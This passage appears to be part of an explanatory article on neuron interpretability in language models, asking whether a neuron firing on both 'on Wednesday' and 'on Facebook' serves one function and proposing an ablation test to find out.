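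These results concern how many neurons take part in a prediction, not what any of them responds to, so they neither support nor contradict the claim that a neuron's label can describe a meaning when the neuron responds to a grammatical template. They make it less surprising that Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that could change an answer. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate by labelling neurons. That study would be more relevant here, especially if it included phrases matched for grammar.

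### A shared job for "on Wednesday" and "on Facebook"

To find out whether the "on" neuron has one job, we need to know which next words it makes more likely. If a is its activation and v its fixed vector, its direct effect on the score of a possible next word is roughly

change in score = a (u · v)

where u is the vector that the model uses to score that word. Raising a word's score by s multiplies its odds, compared with a word whose score does not change, by eˢ.

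The second invented neuron has an activation of 0.7 after "on Wednesday" and 0.3 after "on Facebook". In one version of this neuron, u · v is 2 for a comma and 0 for everything else. In the other, u · v is 3 for the word "morning" and 0 for everything else.

| | Odds of a comma, first version | Odds of "morning", second version |
|---|---|---|
| After "on Wednesday" | × 4.1 | × 8.2 |
| After "on Facebook" | × 1.8 | × 2.5 |

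Both versions of the neuron fire on exactly the same inputs, so no test of inputs could distinguish them. A comma commonly follows both phrases, so the comma version's effect suits both. The "morning" version pushes the model towards a worse prediction when it fires on "on Facebook", because "on Facebook morning" is not normal English. That firing is therefore an error in the model as well as in the label.

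The formula leaves out the final rescaling and everything that later layers do with the contribution. A fuller test would collect real sentences containing each phrase and run the model twice, once normally and once with the neuron's activation set to its average. The neuron's benefit for a sentence would be

benefit = ln p(next word, neuron intact) − ln p(next word, neuron ablated)

where the next word is the one that actually follows in the text. A positive average means that the neuron improves the prediction. The likely results would point to different readings:

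| Benefit after "on Wednesday" | Benefit after "on Facebook" | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive, through the same next words | one job, which the label missed |
| positive | positive, through different next words | two jobs after the same preposition |
| positive | negative | an error that harms the prediction |
| positive | about zero | a side effect with little consequence |
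| about zero | about zero, unless many neurons are ablated together | a single neuron is too small a unit |

The test should list the words that account for the benefit as well as measure its size, because a neuron that made commas more likely and one that made "and" more likely could both improve predictions after "on Facebook". It should also include the other phrases from the crossed test, such as "before Facebook", to check that the effect disappears when the neuron is silent. A single neuron's effect is likely to be small, so the averages would need many sentences.

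Nobody has published such a measurement for the weekday neuron. The "John" and Titanic neurons show that inputs that seemed unrelated can have an output in common, but those neurons come from newer models, and in both cases the common output is a particular next word. "On Wednesday" and "on Facebook" share no obvious next word except general ones like commas and "and". The weekday neuron may have a single function, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that its label is wrong.

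Whether the firing counts as an error also depends on how the neuron is used. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by both their inputs and their outputs. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If a neuron is used to detect weekdays, firing on "on Facebook" is a false alarm, even if the neuron makes the right punctuation more likely in both cases. The same study also used neurons to steer what a model writes, about as successfully as trained methods. The neuron's output matters more for steering, since amplifying the comma version of the "on" neuron to get more weekdays would produce more commas.
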